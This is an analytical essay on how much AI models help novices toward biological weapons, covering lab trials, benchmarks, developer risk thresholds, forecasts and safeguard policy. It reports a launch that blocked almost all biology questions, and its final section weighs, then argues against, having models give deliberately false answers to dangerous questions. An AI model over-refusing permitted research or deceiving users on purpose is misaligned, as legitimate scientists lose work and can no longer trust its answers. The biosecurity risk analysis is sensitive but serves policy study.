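Whether a model outperforms people at troubleshooting can depend on the form of the question. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports two troubleshooting tests on the same group of models. On 350 virology questions from SecureBio, every model beat the human average of 40%. The other test used 108 common laboratory protocols, each with a glaring error added. Models were given a description of the bad result and had to propose the fix, with no options to choose from. Every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates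 and at least a year of laboratory experience. Those models are now more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of current ability.

### The AI Security Institute's findings

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is more favourable to the models. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, wrote open-ended questions about common laboratory problems. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 the best systems scored almost 90% higher than the experts, which implies a score of about 83%. AI judges marked the answers, and the institute acknowledges that checking the quality of these judges is still a problem.

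Another of the institute's tests comes much closer to a novice's situation. It pairs photographs with questions, worded as a novice might word them, about problems a beginner would meet while following a protocol, such as contamination or a confusing instrument reading. Until 2025, the models' answers were far worse than the advice of a PhD student in a relevant laboratory. In mid-2025, models outperformed experts for the first time.

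This is good evidence that models can cope with unskilled wording and interpret photographs. But the researchers chose the photographs, so they had already decided what was worth looking at. Many participants in the 2025 laboratory trial never uploaded an image.

The institute also studied people, and found that the odds of writing a feasible procedure for a virology task were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used models as for people with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the group with models would have. The institute checked its scoring by trying selected procedures in a laboratory.

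That result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview, in which none of the biologists produced a complete procedure. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, and the grading standards did differ. The institute scored out of ten, with a score below five meaning an essential component was missing, while Anthropic's graders counted critical failures.

The institute describes its internal studies of laboratory work only briefly. It reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and no comparison with novices who lacked a model. The link between use and success may also exist because more determined people asked more questions and worked harder at the bench. The institute's finding suggests that models can help novices, but it is far from conclusive,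 since Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success.

### Questions a novice does not know to ask

Suppose an expert and a novice run the same experiment and neither gets a result. The expert tells the model what the comparison samples showed, which step last gave a good result and what was different this time. The novice says only that it didn't work. The model may be able to explain how to fix every possible fault, but only the expert has given it enough information to identify this one.

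The difference can add months of work, even if the model's list of possible causes is perfect. Suppose a failure has 12 equally likely causes, and testing each takes two weeks. A novice who works through the list will need 6.5 tests on average, or 13 weeks. An expert whose description of the failure rules out all but three causes will need two tests on average, or four weeks.

A model can narrow this gap by asking the novice for specific information, such as a photograph or the result of a particular comparison. These questions make up for some of the novice's lack of skill in describing a problem. They help when the novice has the information but didn't think to mention it, but not when the novice never ran the comparison or can't recognise a bad result and reports that the step went well. Given a false report, the model can reason correctly and still rule out the real cause.

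Handling clumsy wording better therefore solves only part of the problem. The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested gave much better answers to the novices' original questions, but those questions had to contain enough information to answer. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, people often left out relevant symptoms. That study used 2024 models, and current ones may be better at prompting people for missing details. But patients can usually feel their symptoms, while a novice may see the sign of a failed experiment and not recognize it.

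A model that watched the work continuously through a camera would depend less on what the novice chose to report. It could point out a slip in technique as it happened. An early attempt in the Los Alamos pilot went badly, but models have improved a great deal since then, so it is a poor guide to what current models could do. A camera would still miss some important conditions, such as whether a material has spoiled.

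### Handing computational steps to an agent

If an AI agent does a step itself, the novice doesn't have to describe the problem or follow instructions. This is most practical for computational work. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers describing them and recovered 82% of the original performance on average. The original performance gave a clear standard to measure against.

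In a RAND report, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on specialised biology software that normally requires expertise. Many scored around 80% when asked to name a program for a stated function. All of them did worse on a second set of questions, which described a goal and left the model to work out what kind of program it needed. Because the two sets contained different questions, the drop is only a rough measure of the added difficulty.

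The researchers then had agents operate two programs. The agents often succeeded, but most were inconsistent, and their success depended on the protein. Many failures came from mishandling data or from mistakes in working unsupervised. A user with good computing skills but no knowledge of biology might have caught some of these failures.

Lee and colleagues also varied how much biology the instructions contained, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More detail helped on some tasks but not reliably. On one task, many models did worse with more information, probably because the information was unrelated to their mistakes. The researchers conclude that even an expert in biology may struggle to predict what an agent needs to be told. This counts against the strong form of the argument, because an expert gains little from extra knowledge if passing it on doesn't improve the agent's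 work.

Experts may still have an advantage over novices after the agent finishes. The study assessed whether agents carried out the procedure properly, not whether the resulting designs would work. An agent's own tests have the same limitation. Delegating to an agent therefore removes many errors from the computational part of a project but leaves the novice to find the rest in the lab.

### Do novices learn to check as they go?

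Someone who works with a model for months might learn enough to catch its mistakes. The benefit would be modest at first. In the 20-step example with 5% of the advice wrong, a novice who learned to catch 30% of errors instead of 10% would raise their chance of success from 40% to 49%.

Whether novices learn probably depends on how they use the model. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. One group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and the other worked without it. In the two experiments on fractions, the researchers had given the AI the solutions in advance. They then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which people could solve or skip.

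| Experiment | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The second experiment tested everyone before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was also no longer statistically significant.

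In the second version, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. When they later worked without it, they solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had performed similarly at the start, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse later without it. A version designed to teach reduced the harm.

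Participants in these experiments used the AI for only about ten to fifteen minutes, and those solving fractions earned the same whether or not they got the answers right. Someone pursuing their own weapons project has more reason to persist, and would normally keep access to the model. Their unaided performance would still matter when the model is wrong about a step and can't correct itself, because they would have to solve that step without it. A person who has copied every earlier answer will have had little practice, and may be quicker to give up.

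None of the experiments tested whether people became better at spotting wrong answers. The closest evidence comes from the 2025 laboratory trial, where participants lost confidence in the models over eight weeks, but many were still using the wrong pieces of DNA at the end. Novices who ask for explanations and test their own predictions could do better, but they would lose some of the speed that made the model attractive.

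### People who are skilled with AI but not with biology

Some people know little biology but are very good at getting reliable work out of models. They know how to give a model the context it needs, break up a long task, have separate sessions check each other and recognise when a conversation has gone wrong. Studies usually classify people as novices or experts by their scientific training, so they don't distinguish this group from other novices.

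Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that getting the best scientific performance from models still takes substantial expertise in both science and language models, and often several rounds of revision. When users steered a model poorly, its capabilities "rapidly diminished". Skill with AI can make up for some of a novice's poor judgement. Anthropic expected better prompting and software to reduce invented citations and how often models lose track of a user's requirements in long sessions. It did not say the same about models underestimating biological complexity or missing how small errors build up over a long programme of work. Dealing with those errors seems to require scientific expertise.

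In an exercise with Mythos 5, two-person teams that combined different skills had two days to plan a defence against a crop disease. Graders estimated that the results represented 40 to 95 working days. Teams with general biologists did better overall than those with specialists in plant disease, but teams with specialists did slightly better in the later exercise with Mythos 5.1. Specialist knowledge therefore seems to have made little consistent difference. Neither exercise shows how someone skilled with AI would have done without a biologist.

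A trial could test whether skill with AI makes up for a lack of biology training by giving the same task to people with and without that training, some in each group skilled with AI and some not. If the AI-skilled novices came close to the biologists, poor detection would be much less of an obstacle than studies of ordinary beginners suggest. The Scale AI and SecureBio study included some novices with AI experience but did not compare them with the other novices.

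Any advantage that skilled AI users have may spread quickly to beginners. Becoming a virologist takes years, but developers can build much of the skill in using AI into their products, through routines that ask for missing details or send a plan to a second model for criticism. Beginners could then benefit from these routines without knowing they exist.

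## Should risk assessments count on novices being misled?

The companies that build the strongest AI models mostly do not count on wrong advice to stop novices. Anthropic and OpenAI protect their models as if someone with basic training could use them to cause severe harm, although neither has shown that such a person could. An assessor might still argue that the real risk is lower because novices miss so many errors. The safety of relying on that argument depends on how long errors keep holding novices back and on what a misled attacker does after failing.

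### Thresholds for helping novices

Many developers decide in advance which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to release without safeguards. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. The Forum suggests testing for this by asking novices to simulate the core steps of an attack, with and without a model, and comparing how often they succeed.

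A simulation in which novices use a model's advice already includes the effect of wrong advice, because misled participants fail. An assessor who lowered the uplift estimate again because novices miss errors would count that effect twice. Written tests of a model working alone don't include it.

A model reaches CB-1, the lower of Anthropic's thresholds, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. In the summary of its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model has this ability, but it later writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 mark that Anthropic considers notable, but these tests were automated and involved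 no novices.

The uncertainty makes little practical difference, because Anthropic applies the same protections either way, including filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model. Anthropic considers the remaining risk of catastrophe low but not negligible. But a developer that has already assumed the worst has less reason to find out whether it is true. Anthropic acknowledges that once the protections are in place, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold.

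A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's executives expected some successors of o3 to reach this level. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it treated the reasoning version as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence. It has since done the same with all three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework used "novice" for anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is closer to Anthropic's science graduate than to a complete beginner.

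Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its threshold on attackers' resources rather than their training. A model reaches the critical level if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to cause severe additional expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. A lower level covers attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. According to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, a Google DeepMind vice president, said in July 2026 that no model had yet reached the critical level.

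| Developer | Whom the threshold concerns | What the model must make possible | How the developer applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (CB-1) | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining, and using, a known type of weapon | Treats its strongest models as having reached it |
| OpenAI (High) | Novices | Creating severe biological harm | Treats the GPT-5.6 models as having reached it |
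| Google (critical level) | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | Said in July 2026 that it had not been reached |

Google expects actors with low to medium resources to gain the most from a model. If those actors also tend to be less skilled, that counts against the strong form of the argument, in which experts gain more than novices. But resources are not the same as skill, since a poor group may include a trained biologist and a rich one may not.

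Google could have reached its different conclusion even if its models are as capable as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, because its definition takes expected harm into account. Expected harm depends on how many people try, how much a model raises their chance of success and how much damage a success would do. A model raises that chance less when novices miss its errors, which lowers expected harm. But Google called its harm estimates for Gemini 3 Pro "highly uncertain" because there is so little data, and nobody has good figures for how often novices miss errors in this kind of work. OpenAI and Anthropic don't need such figures because they assume that a novice could succeed.

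### Mistakes that take expertise to catch

Anthropic does give weight to undetected errors at its higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns new kinds of weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2 partly because catching the model's mistakes takes significant expertise.

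This reasoning makes sense, because a model can't replace a specialist if the team needs a specialist to check the model's advice. But the argument depends on how much expertise the checking takes. If an ordinary trained biologist could catch the errors, a well-resourced team could hire one, and the errors would only slow the team down. Anthropic could test this by giving the same flawed plans to world-leading specialists and ordinary biologists, and counting the errors each group catches.

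Mowshowitz asks Anthropic to explain what result would have put Mythos 5.2 over the CB-2 threshold. The same question applies to the models' mistakes. Without a stated rate at which the models make errors or novices detect them, outsiders can't tell how close the models are to the point where their mistakes no longer provide reassurance.

Anthropic judges that the model is below CB-2, but it does not rely on the mistakes alone and restricts access to the model's help with biology research that could be used for harm. These restrictions are mainly a response to skilled users. WDBO reports that Anthropic aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices because it considered those models far too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology.

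Recent cases suggest that skilled users are a real concern. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a report on misuse it had stopped since the previous December, including biological misuse. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the company had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. These cases show why a developer would need biological safeguards even if every novice failed. However, Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had caught, so they don't show whether scientists outnumber novices among would-be attackers.

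### What forecasters expected from the 2025 trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial before they came out. Parry and colleagues report the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

| Group | With the internet alone | With models as well |
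|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Overall, the median forecast was almost twice the actual result for novices without models and about five times the actual result for novices who had them.

The virologists' estimates were the furthest off, mainly because they expected far too much of novices without AI. They may have forgotten how long it took them to learn the techniques. Developers rely on experts like these to judge how dangerous a model is, so this error could make novices seem more capable than they are. There were only 17 virologists, though, so the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

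The respondents also estimated the risk that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

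The forecasters lowered their estimates of what novices could do in the laboratory by more than their estimates of outbreak risk. The modest change in outbreak risk is reasonable, because laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people can also cause outbreaks. If a future trial found that 25% of novices with AI models succeeded and only 5% of those without, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

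The forecasters learned that the models had not helped much, but they did not learn why. The result should hold for some time if the main obstacle was hands-on skill, but a better model could overturn it if the obstacle was bad advice. The median forecast was that 7% of novices with models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030, which suggests that most forecasters expected the obstacles to last.

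Those forecasts now look low. The respondents made them before Rodriguez and colleagues found how many participants had followed unworkable cloning plans. 2026 models could reduce that problem, although virus production would still hold many novices back. Parry and colleagues themselves note that AI progress on benchmarks has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

### Results that arrive after newer models

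In the commentary for METR, Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, concludes that such studies are too slow for the decisions they are meant to inform. Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new leading models came out during the trial. The recount that identified the faulty plans appeared more than a year after participants left the laboratory.

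Developers used to be able to rule out danger more quickly, because models did worse than experts on biology tests. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so developers can no longer rule out danger this way. Righetti therefore wants regular trials alongside the tests that developers run on each new model, to show how much the test scores mean in practice.

Counting on novices being misled works only if the developer can respond when that assumption proves wrong. If a trial finds that a model on a company's own servers helps novices more than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards. It can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the assumption is riskier for downloadable models. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to reduce its errors, or check its answers with a newer model.

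Righetti also cautions that nobody knows whether trials understate or overstate how much AI would help in real life. They may understate it because participants are slow to learn to use AI well, and because outside developers can take months to build tools that make a model more useful. They may overstate it because the organisers supply the laboratory and materials, and participants do not have to hide what they are doing.

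Righetti still thinks the trial showed that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had believed. But developers should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since recent filters probably took months to develop. Using the filters early also gives developers time to reduce mistaken refusals. If a developer waits for novices to start succeeding, one new model could remove the obstacle before the developer's safeguards are ready.

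### Is a failed attacker harmless?

Counting on novices being misled assumes that a misled attacker does little harm. This is most plausible when the attempt produces nothing. But a failed attempt to make a weapon can still hurt people nearby, and novices are more likely than experts to have accidents.

If unsafe advice injures the attacker, the effect on other people depends largely on whether the agent is contagious. If it isn't, the injury may end the project, and a hospital visit may expose it. If it is, the attacker could infect family members or hospital staff and start an outbreak, which is a good reason for the forecasters' definition of a human-caused outbreak to include accidents.

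A failed attacker may also try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the project with probability q, because the attacker gives up, gets hurt or gets caught. If the attempts are independent, the chance of eventual success is:

p / [p + q(1 − p)]

The table uses the novice's chances of success in the 20-step example.

| Share of advice that is wrong | If every failure ends the project | If half of failures do | If one in ten does |
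|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 16% |
| 10% | 15% | 26% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 57% | 87% |

With unreliable advice, a novice who can keep trying is more than eight times as likely to succeed as one who gets a single attempt. This figure somewhat overstates the danger, because a model that repeats the same error will often make later attempts fail too. Even so, wrong advice protects the public much better when a failed attempt makes it hard to try again.

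Failures can give the authorities more chances to notice an attacker. An attacker who fails has to buy more materials, spend longer on the project and ask more questions. If the attacker uses a chatbot on a company's servers, the company may see those questions. Anthropic has shared information with the authorities about some of the misuse it stopped.

But someone has to monitor the questions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, no company sees their questions.

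Failed attacks can also go unrecognised. In 1993 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released bacteria from a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but officials did not work out what the cult was doing. The attack failed, but in 1995 the cult killed people on the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent.

### When many people try

A low chance of success for each novice can add up to a serious risk if many try. If each serious attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, ten attempts have about a 1% chance of producing at least one success, and 1,000 have about a 63% chance. Most people who might want to cause mass deaths never make a serious attempt, and nobody knows how many more would try if AI made it look easier. Wrong advice could increase the number of attempts, since a plausible but faulty plan might persuade someone to start.

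These figures assume that novices fail independently, but people who use the same model may all receive the same wrong advice. Suppose 1,000 novices are stuck on the same mistake, and the next model has a 10% chance of fixing it, which would give each novice a 1% chance of success. The average number of successes is still one, but the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 10%. If the model does fix the mistake, about ten people succeed instead of one or two.

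A shared mistake in AI advice can protect the public well for years and then stop protecting anyone after a single model release. Novices' past failures would give little warning, because they would look the same whether or not the mistake was about to be corrected. Novices' own laboratory skills would probably improve more gradually, since each person has to learn separately.

Thresholds based on expected harm, like Google's, have an advantage here because they can account for the number of attempts. A threshold based on whether a model can meaningfully help one novice doesn't specify how small a chance of success is acceptable when many people might try.

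### Should models give false answers on purpose?

If novices can't detect wrong advice, developers could have models answer dangerous questions with plausible mistakes instead of refusing. This might work, since the study by Scale AI and SecureBio found that misleading answers often hindered novices more than refusals did.

The closest test so far is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), whose main aim was to remove dangerous knowledge. The researchers filtered material on potentially dangerous biology out of a body of text, then trained fairly small models from scratch on the rest. These models knew much less about the subject and lost no measurable ability in others. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing material. But they could still use dangerous information when given it, for example from a web search.

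The researchers also trained some versions on documents containing false information about these subjects, which seems to have added little to the effect of the filtering. They measured what the models knew but didn't test how people responded, so the study can't show how often a novice would believe a false answer or how soon an expert would notice it.

False answers would work least well against the most capable attackers. Suppose a model's advice in the 20-step example is correct except for one deliberate error at an essential step. The novice, who catches 10% of errors, would succeed 10% of the time, while the expert, who catches 80%, would succeed 80% of the time. Once attackers knew about the policy, they would also have good reason to check answers against other sources, which a novice could do by asking a different company's model.

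Giving false answers would mostly harm legitimate users. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it is hard to tell dangerous requests from ordinary research. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company later cut the number of blocks by about 85%, while still barring risky work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If Fable had given false answers instead of refusing, roughly 85% of them would have gone to questions that Anthropic later decided were acceptable.

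A student who followed a deliberately wrong procedure might also get hurt, and a doctor might pass a false claim on to a patient. People who knew that a model sometimes gave deliberately false answers about biology would trust its correct answers less, including its safety warnings.

A scientist whose question an AI model refuses knows to look elsewhere or apply for access to a less restricted model, but one who receives a false answer might find out only after months of failed experiments. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions.
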